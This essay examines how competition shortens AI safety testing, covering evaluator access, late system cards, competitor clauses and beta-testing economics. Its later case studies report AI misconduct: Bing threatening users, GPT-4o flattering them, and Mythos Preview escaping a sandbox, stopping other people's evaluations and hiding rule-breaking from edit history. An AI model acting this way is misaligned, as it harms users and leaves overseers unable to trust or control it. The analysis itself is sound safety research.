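Independent testers are less likely than employees to share the company's wish for an early launch, but they depend on the company for access. In its April 2025 assessment of OpenAI's o3, METR said it had tested the model "in a relatively short time" and with only simple software around it. It expected that more effort would have drawn out higher performance. METR was saying on the record, and more politely, what the anonymous testers had told the Financial Times a few days earlier.

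The timing of safety tests matters as well as their length. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) published companies' answers to a survey that asked whether outside safety tests had finished before staff began using a model widely. One company said that only the tests for hacking, scheming and awareness of being tested had all finished by then. Another said that the outside tests had finished afterwards, so any risk from staff use was already present before the testers completed their work.

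In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Two months later the company announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would send what its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls embedded assessors. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said this fell well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. Under Apollo's terms, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance.

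OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, the company's frontier assurances lead, said OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to some of the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims.

Even this restricted access is broader than what evaluators usually had in 2025, when they mostly tested a finished model shortly before launch. An assessor who follows training for months depends less on the last few days. But if a deadline cut the final tests short, internal messages would be among the best places to find out why, and assessors can't read them.

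### Safety documents that came after the model

Developers usually report their test results in a document called a system card or model card. When the card comes out after the model, people are already using the product by the time the public learns what the company tested.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 under the label "experimental" and soon opened it to people who used its chatbot for free. It published a model card about three weeks later. Google defended the delay by saying that an experimental release was a way to gather feedback, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. That happened in June, so the card was early by Google's standard. But the label mainly delayed when Google considered the documentation due, and it did not reduce the risk to the millions of people who could use the model in the meantime.

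OpenAI has had similar gaps. In April 2025 it promised to keep publishing its safety findings with each frontier model, "just as we've done" for a list of earlier releases. But two products on the list had gone on sale before their system cards were published. GPT-4o's card came out 87 days after the model, and the card for deep research, an agent that compiles reports from the web, came out 23 days after launch. Also in April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model.

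A late document suggests that a company can launch before it has a complete account of its testing ready for others to examine. The tests themselves may not have been late, since a company can finish testing on Monday, launch on Tuesday and spend three weeks writing up the results. A rival's launch may be one reason for publishing late, but staff shortages or indifference to outside readers would leave the same record.

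The law now gives companies a stronger reason to publish on time. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. It also says OpenAI will consider every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, unless it plans to release a better model within a month. A company that releases models quickly enough would therefore seldom have to revise a report on an old model, even though customers may still be using that model.

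### Rules that change when a rival moves first

Most leading companies have published frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what protections a model needs before release. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that new laws increasingly use these documents to hold companies to account. Some of the rules depend on what competitors do.

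The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower the safeguards it requires of itself in an area where another developer has released a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

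The reasoning is that one company's protections achieve less if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But much depends on the first condition. Suppose three companies' safeguards block 99%, 95% and 80% of dangerous requests. If someone tries the same request on all three and the results are independent, it gets through at least one about 25% of the time. If the two more careful companies both drop to 81%, which is still stronger than the weakest, the request gets through about 48% of the time. No company has gone below the weakest, so standards don't keep falling, but the least careful developer has in effect set the standard for everyone. Only the condition about overall risk rules this out, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition holds.

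The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The framework does not require a public announcement when it does so. OpenAI's legal compliance framework of May 2026 has no clause about rivals, so the company presumably has less freedom to loosen what the law requires.

Anthropic's rules have changed more. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone at the company, says the policy always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. But readers had easily come to think of it as a binding promise. In February 2026, version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* describes a narrower change, saying that pauses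 no longer apply when Anthropic believes it isn't ahead of its competitors. In a passage PC Gamer quotes from the policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

| Policy | If a rival does this | The company's response | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | No meaningful rise in overall risk, a public announcement, and safeguards stronger than the rival's |
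| Anthropic, before February 2026 | Doesn't keep similar commitments | May revise its own | Any limits were Anthropic's to set |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Is level or ahead | Has no duty to pause | None reported |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Uses more effective protections | Must match them | Only if the cost is similar |

The last rule works in the opposite direction from the others, because a rival's good practice raises Anthropic's standard. GovAI also notes that Anthropic didn't lower any existing protection. But some of the more expensive measures, such as a demanding standard for protecting models from theft, became recommendations for the whole industry. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework similarly described some measures as recommendations for the industry because they would protect society only if every relevant company adopted them.

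On City AM's reading, Anthropic's pause rule would lapse when the race is closest. The lead has changed hands so often since late 2025 that a company could truthfully say for much of the year that it wasn't ahead. OpenAI's clause applies only if a rival does something specific and dangerous, so it should apply less often. Neither policy requires the company to wait as long as the 2023 signatories wanted, but Anthropic has recently gone further than its rules require by pausing the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

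Anthropic and OpenAI are both still changing their safety rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its framework because its models came close to the highest level of hacking ability. OpenAI's case for stricter rules also includes what rivals may develop. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the urgency of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

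None of these clauses mentions a launch date or a number of days. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies commonly state when they will run tests, for example during training or before release. OpenAI's legal framework likewise requires tests before release but sets no minimum length. A company can therefore shorten its testing a great deal without invoking a competitor clause or breaking a rule.

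### A review before staff use

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published rules that divide a model's life into three stages. Researchers first train and test the model in isolation, then employees use it for ordinary work, and finally the public gets it. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

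Staff use is already risky, because a model in the second stage can reach the internet and the company's messages, source code and internal systems. In the first review, OpenAI therefore tests whether the model tries to get around security limits, replays records of past programming work to see how it tends to behave, and checks how easily people can monitor it. The second review involves more safety tests and automated attacks on the model. For the most capable models it also includes testing by outside groups, and staff look again at any warnings from the period of internal use.

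This gives OpenAI a better chance of catching problems than a single test just before launch. The weeks of staff use become part of the testing, and reviewers have records of real work to examine. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had already argued that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it called full safety cases an aspiration.

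The rules appear to place outside testing in the second review, which leaves the first largely to OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group can examine the decision at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process, but both are part of the same organisation. This is a weakness when competition is strong, because a company benefits from a better model as soon as its own researchers can use it. A rival's launch could therefore put pressure on OpenAI to shorten both reviews, and if it rushed the first, there would be no public release date to compare.

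## What beta testing finds and what it misses

A company that shortens its own tests can still learn about a product's faults by letting outsiders use it before full release. Software companies have done this for decades, usually by letting in more people at each stage. How well outside use makes up for lost testing time depends on the kind of fault. Users quickly notice when a feature fails on their computer, but they may never complain about a chatbot that flatters them.

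### From alpha to gradual rollout

In an alpha test, staff or a few volunteers use a version that everyone expects to break. Developers can watch them, ask what confused them and send out a corrected version the same day. But alpha testers often know the product too well, as when the people who built a search box already know what to type into it.

In a closed beta, the company invites outsiders, who bring their own files, devices, languages and habits. It usually knows who they are, so it can ask them for details when something fails. But because the company chooses the testers, they may be unusually friendly or expert. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests letting a neutral third party decide who gets early access, to cover a wider range of uses. That could also reassure testers who fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

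An open beta admits anyone, which helps find faults that depend on unusual combinations of circumstances. Suppose a feature fails only with a particular browser, language and account type, each of which 5% of people have. If these are independent, the fault affects one person in 8,000. A closed beta with 500 testers has about a 6% chance of including at least one such person, while an open beta with 100,000 would include about a dozen.

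In a gradual rollout, the company gives the new version to a small share of ordinary users and widens access if nothing goes wrong. The rollout often begins with an A/B test, which randomly assigns people to the old or new version for a fair comparison. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in crashes from 1% to 1.2% of sessions, a company needs roughly 40,000 sessions on each version. A popular chatbot handles that many within minutes. However, an A/B test can only detect changes in things the company chose to measure.

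Beta tests are good at finding obvious faults, as Microsoft's test of its new Bing, a search engine with a built-in chatbot, shows. Microsoft opened it to a limited group in February 2023. After a week, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft*, the company said it needed to improve answers that relied on fresh data, such as sports scores, and to fix slow loading, broken links and bad formatting. The site's writer had received access a week earlier and still couldn't get the chatbot to work. Users notice faults like these immediately, and engineers can usually reproduce them and check that a fix has worked.

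### When to stop testing

Each extra week of testing delays full release, so a developer has to decide when the remaining faults no longer justify the wait. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, describe a widely used answer by Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto. Suppose a program contains a faults, and testers find each remaining one at a rate of b per week. By time t they can expect to have found

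a(1 − e^(−bt))

faults, which leaves a·e^(−bt). Testers find fewer each week because fewer remain.

Let d be the extra cost of fixing a fault after release instead of before it, and k the cost of waiting another week, including sales lost to rivals. At time t, testers are finding ab·e^(−bt) faults a week, and each one they find before release saves d. Waiting pays as long as the weekly saving is larger than k, so the best time to release is when the two are equal:

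ab·d·e^(−bt) = k, which gives t = (1/b) ln(ab·d/k).

For a program with 100 faults, a detection rate of 0.1 a week, and d and k both equal to $10,000, the best release time is 23 weeks, with 10 faults left. By then testers are finding one fault a week, which saves as much as the week costs.

If rivals double the cost of waiting to 20, the best release time falls to 16 weeks, with 20 faults left. The developer pays 100 more for late repairs but avoids about 139 in waiting costs, so it gains by releasing earlier. The table adds two variations.

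| Situation | Best release time | Faults left |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 23 weeks | 10 |
| Rivals double the cost of waiting | 16 weeks | 20 |
| Rivals double the cost of waiting, and a beta doubles the detection rate | 12 weeks | 10 |
| Original example, but each late fault costs twice as much | 30 weeks | 5 |

A beta that doubles the detection rate would thus let the company release earlier still without leaving more faults than in the original example. It might also make waiting less damaging to the company, because customers would already have something to use. Baidu's limited launch of Ernie Bot in 2023 worked partly this way.

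The number of faults left at release is k/(bd), which doesn't depend on how many there were at the start. A program that starts with more faults needs more weeks of testing, but a developer following the formula still releases it with the same number. If waiting is expensive enough, the developer shouldn't test at all. In the original example, that happens when k reaches 100.

The last row of the table matters most to users. Awasthi and Chaudhary count only the company's cost of fixing a fault, but some of the harm usually falls on customers and bystanders. If each late fault costs other people another 10, counting that harm would double d and justify seven more weeks of testing. A company under pressure from rivals therefore has reason to release earlier than would be best for everyone, both because waiting is expensive and because other people bear part of the harm.

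Hosting software narrows this gap a little. As *Patching the Cloud* notes, a vendor that runs the software for its customers bears more of the costs of defects than one whose customers run it themselves. Most leading American AI models are hosted, but the developer of a chatbot that gives someone dangerous medical advice may pay only if that person complains or sues.

In the basic model, testers also find faults at a steady rate from the first week. Awasthi and Chaudhary describe an alternative by Mitsuru Ohba in which faults depend on one another and discovery starts slowly. At a rate of 0.2 a week, a test lasting two and a half weeks would find only 9% of the faults, compared with 39% in the basic model. Ohba's model seems closer to exploratory testing of AI, since people testing GPT-4 did not find some dangerous capabilities until two months into their work.

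### The case for releasing early and patching

An earlier release with more faults can still be good for customers. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a company that chooses when to release a program and how much to spend on repairing it afterwards. Patching a program costs roughly the same whether it has a thousand users or a million, because copying the patch costs almost nothing, whereas a carmaker that finds a faulty brake has to replace it in every car. A software company therefore has an incentive to release a buggier product early and patch it once the market is larger.

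The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* concludes that a monopolist releases software with fewer bugs than would be best for society, but releases it too late. Customers would be better off getting a buggier product sooner and patches later. In the earlier version's model of two competing firms, the firm with the more valuable product always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers get more value from it overall because they can use it sooner and the firm invests more in patches.

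This is the best economic argument against treating every rushed launch as harmful, and it applies to much of what AI companies sell. If a hosted coding assistant formats its answers badly for a week, customers lose little and the company can fix it for everyone at once. But the argument holds only if the patch reaches all the users and the early benefits outweigh the harm done before it arrives.

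### Failures that occur once in 100,000 conversations

*A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) explains that the Goel-Okumoto model assumes each fault has a constant chance of being found and that repairs are instant and perfect. Both assumptions often fail for AI models. A language model chooses each fragment of text partly at random, so it can answer the same question well thousands of times and then answer it dangerously. An ordinary bug is usually a specific mistake in the code, but developers can't fix a dangerous answer by deleting a faulty line. They have to make bad answers less likely through further training or block them with a separate filter, and either fix can cause new problems.

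It is therefore more useful to think of the fault as a tendency with some probability p. If conversations are independent, the chance of seeing the failure at least once in N of them is

1 − (1 − p)^N, or about 1 − e^(−pN) when p is small.

Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one conversation out of 100,000. A beta test with 20,000 conversations has an 18% chance of producing the failure. A million conversations would almost certainly produce it, about 10 times on average. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, it would happen about 5,000 times a week.

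Someone also has to notice the failure and report it. If one in 20 people who encountered it did so, the company would have a 39% chance of receiving at least one report from a million conversations. Automated monitoring helps with failures that another program can detect, such as a deleted file, but it helps less with harmful advice that sounds sensible.

Confirming a repair can take even longer than finding the fault. Suppose further training reduces the failure rate to one in a million. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, testers would need about three million conversations without a failure. With an ordinary bug, an engineer can often check the fix by repeating the steps that caused the bug.

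Developers can improve these odds by testing the kind of conversation in which the failure occurs. Suppose it happens once in 1,000 very long chats and never in shorter ones, and that 1% of chats are very long. The overall rate is still one in 100,000. Testers would probably miss the failure in 20,000 ordinary chats, but they would see it about 20 times in 20,000 very long ones. Adding testers helps little if they all stop after a few questions. The Bing chatbot had this kind of problem, with failures that emerged in long chats.

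### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft had tested the new Bing before release. In April 2023, the company described using "state-of-the-art methods" to identify and reduce potential harms, and said it expected to keep learning as more people used the product (Microsoft, 2023). The limited preview reached selected users in more than 169 countries, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, published after the first week.

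OnMSFT reported that 71% of users' ratings of the chatbot's answers were positive, so the preview went well by the usual measure. But people were also using it for entertainment and general conversation, which Microsoft hadn't fully expected. In sessions of 15 or more questions, some of which lasted two hours, Bing could repeat itself or be provoked into answers outside its "designed tone". That was a mild description of the conversations users were posting online, in which the chatbot had insulted some people, threatened others and declared its love for a journalist.

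Microsoft responded by limiting chats to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its answer. Microsoft said that most people found what they wanted within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The cap kept chats well below the length at which trouble had appeared, without changing the model. Microsoft later raised the limits in steps to 10 turns per session and 120 per day, according to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*.

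This was one of the more successful uses of a preview. Microsoft contained most of the problem within days by setting a limit that was easy to impose and could be relaxed as the product improved. In May, Microsoft called real-world testing in preview critical to Bing's success. Companies naturally describe their own previews that way, but users did find a fault that Microsoft's own tests had missed or underestimated.

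They had to experience the problem themselves to find it, though, and long conversations were not an unusual use of a chatbot. A few paid testers told to keep talking for two hours would probably have discovered much the same thing, although Microsoft did need real users to learn how often people wanted such conversations.

### Flattery that users liked

Two years later, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o with real users and wrongly concluded that it was ready to release. All ChatGPT users received the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

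The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train the model. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, so the ratings probably made the problem worse.

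Before release, OpenAI put the update through automated tests, safety tests, hands-on use by its own experts and an A/B test with a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly worried about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. It had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

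A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The company had trained the model partly to earn good ratings and then judged it partly by its ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter would look better on the test. The in-house experts came closer to finding the flattery than the outside users did, which is the reverse of what people usually expect from a beta.

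The wide release exposed the problem quickly. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback was faster than almost any repair a maker of physical goods could manage, and it fits the argument for selling first and fixing later. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and returning them to the old model couldn't undo a decision someone had made on the new one's advice. OpenAI acknowledged possible risks to mental health. It also hadn't announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle, so users were testing a new version without knowing it.

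A slower rollout would have limited the harm. If OpenAI had kept the update to 1% of users until Sunday, it would have reached at most about five million people. A smaller group might have taken longer to report the problem, but three days is a short delay, and no rival was forcing the company to change the model's personality that week.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch even when the numbers looked good, to add tests for sycophancy, and in some cases to run an opt-in alpha phase in which volunteers give direct feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer, had called the first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality.

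Alpha testers agree to take part, and they can explain in written comments what bothers them, which a thumbs-up rating doesn't show. But volunteers who enjoy trying new models may differ from the people most at risk from a flattering one, such as someone asking for advice during a crisis. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't fully appreciated how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and recruiting more enthusiasts might not have revealed this.

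### GPT-2 and weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o because the model ran on computers it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw it. People can keep, alter and share their copies, and nobody can make them install a fix. This makes d much larger in the release formula, so the developer should test for longer before publishing.

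OpenAI tried to reduce this risk with GPT-2 in 2019 by publishing the model in stages over nine months. It released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, and later versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own report, the company feared that people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse. Between stages it looked for misuse and worked with outside researchers.

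OpenAI felt confident publishing the two largest versions because it had found minimal evidence of misuse, learned from partners and seen useful applications. The lack of observed misuse was a weak test of the danger, although people who thought OpenAI too cautious can cite it. The largest version was about 12 times the size of the smallest, and propagandists had less reason to use the smaller versions because they wrote less convincingly. Successful misuse might also have gone unnoticed. The staged release provided better evidence about whether people wanted to misuse language models at all than about what they could do with the best one.

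OpenAI also couldn't undo any stage. If it had found a serious problem with the 355-million-parameter version after publishing it, it could have withheld the larger ones but couldn't have recalled that one. The method works only if problems appear first in the weaker versions.

Staged release also requires the developer to keep control of the larger versions until it is ready to release them. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service, before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the service opened. Twelve days is far too short for serious research into a model's social effects, which takes weeks or months and sometimes years. An open-weight developer that plans to learn from a hosted beta needs security good enough to keep the weights from leaking before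 the beta ends.

### Mythos Preview and the faults that staff found

The most worrying behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 appeared before any outside partner was officially using the model. Anthropic was concerned enough about the model's abilities to add a new step before letting staff use it widely. It kept the model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen checks. These checks, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, included replaying a week of real coding requests from staff and having security specialists try to get the model to steal its own weights.

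The team found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own and recommended going ahead. Staff began using an early version on 24 February. Over the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions.

In one behavioural test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and send the researcher a message. It did, and then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In another incident, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation running on a server, and it stopped all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it, in one case by keeping their changes out of a file's edit history.

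That last rate is below one in 100,000, so the 24-hour check would probably have missed such behaviour even with perfectly realistic tests. Anthropic gives this as one of three reasons for the failure. The other two are that its automated tester couldn't convincingly imitate the very long working sessions in which the trouble occurred, and that restricting the model to a small group for safety also restricted the variety of work it did. A longer check would have made rare behaviour easier to catch, but a company can't expose a model to the full range of staff work while protecting its staff from it.

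Anthropic changed the model's training in response and found no clear case of a cover-up in the final version. It considers the behaviour greatly improved but not entirely gone. It also says the new check was worth having and will be repeated.

Staff use of this kind is an alpha test, and alpha testing is more dangerous with AI agents than with earlier software. An unfinished word processor might lose a tester's document, but an unfinished agent with passwords and an internet connection can damage systems that belong to people who never agreed to test it, as OpenAI's models did when they hacked Hugging Face in July. Beta testing starts too late to prevent harm during training or alpha testing.

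Anthropic gave outsiders access to Mythos Preview mainly to find faults in other software rather than in the model itself. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that Anthropic decided not to release it generally. Under its *Project Glasswing* (2026), companies and other organisations that maintain important software used the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within two months, and announces about 150 new members. Willison considered the extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off.

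For the public version, Anthropic also had to test the filters meant to stop misuse. It planned to launch them first with a less dangerous model from its Opus line. Like the staged release of GPT-2, this plan has a weakness, because attackers will try harder to get past the filters when the model behind them is more useful. But Anthropic could change its hosted filters at any time, which OpenAI couldn't do with GPT-2's weights after publishing them.

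On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that no developer, itself included, yet had strong enough safeguards for a general release, as far as it knew. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public and said the new filters were "now robust enough". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company's position had changed.

The two statements may be compatible. In the earlier one, Anthropic described the challenge as making filters both strong and precise. Fable 5's filters were deliberately imprecise. For example, they sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model. A company can release sooner if it accepts that it will block many harmless requests. Still, a week is a short time for such a large change in Anthropic's stated position, and the announcement doesn't explain what happened in between.

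Anthropic had also paid outsiders to attack the filters. In more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that gets around the filters for many kinds of request, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. The rephrased question that reportedly led the US government to force Fable 5 offline three days after launch may have been a much narrower trick than the testers were looking for. If a million people each used Fable 5 for an hour on its first day, their combined use would pass 1,000 hours in about a minute and a half. Even if only a tiny fraction of them were trying to defeat the filters, they would soon try things that the paid testers hadn't.

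### What companies promise with a preview

Companies use several labels for models they don't consider finished, and the same label can mean very different things. The table compares what some companies offered under these labels.

| Label | Product | Who could use it | What the company said it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited preview | Microsoft's Bing, 2023 | Selected people in more than 169 countries | Learn from feedback and widen access |
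| Experimental | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Soon anyone, including free users | Publish safety documents at general availability |
| Opt-in alpha | OpenAI's later ChatGPT updates | Volunteers, in some cases | Collect direct feedback before launch |
| Research preview | Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 2026 | About 50 organisations at first, for cybersecurity only | Report publicly within 90 days, with no plan for general release |
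| Preview | OpenAI's GPT-5.6, 2026 | Partners the government had approved | Release it more widely later |

Microsoft was recruiting users worldwide for its "preview", while Anthropic was keeping the public out of its own. Google's "experimental" model was available to more people than either. Customers can't tell from these labels how much testing a model has had or how much harm it could do.

A preview also doesn't have to be free or short. Anthropic gave its partners up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview and priced further use at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, more than twice what it later charged for Fable 5, the finished product. Organisations will pay a lot for an unfinished model if nothing else can do the same work, so a company under competitive pressure can start earning before it finishes testing.

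Testing can also continue after general release. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone without a preview label, but its safeguards were still in something close to an open beta. Anthropic said at the time that the filters would sometimes block harmless requests and that it would refine them after launch. The filters activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and partly to find the filters' mistakes.
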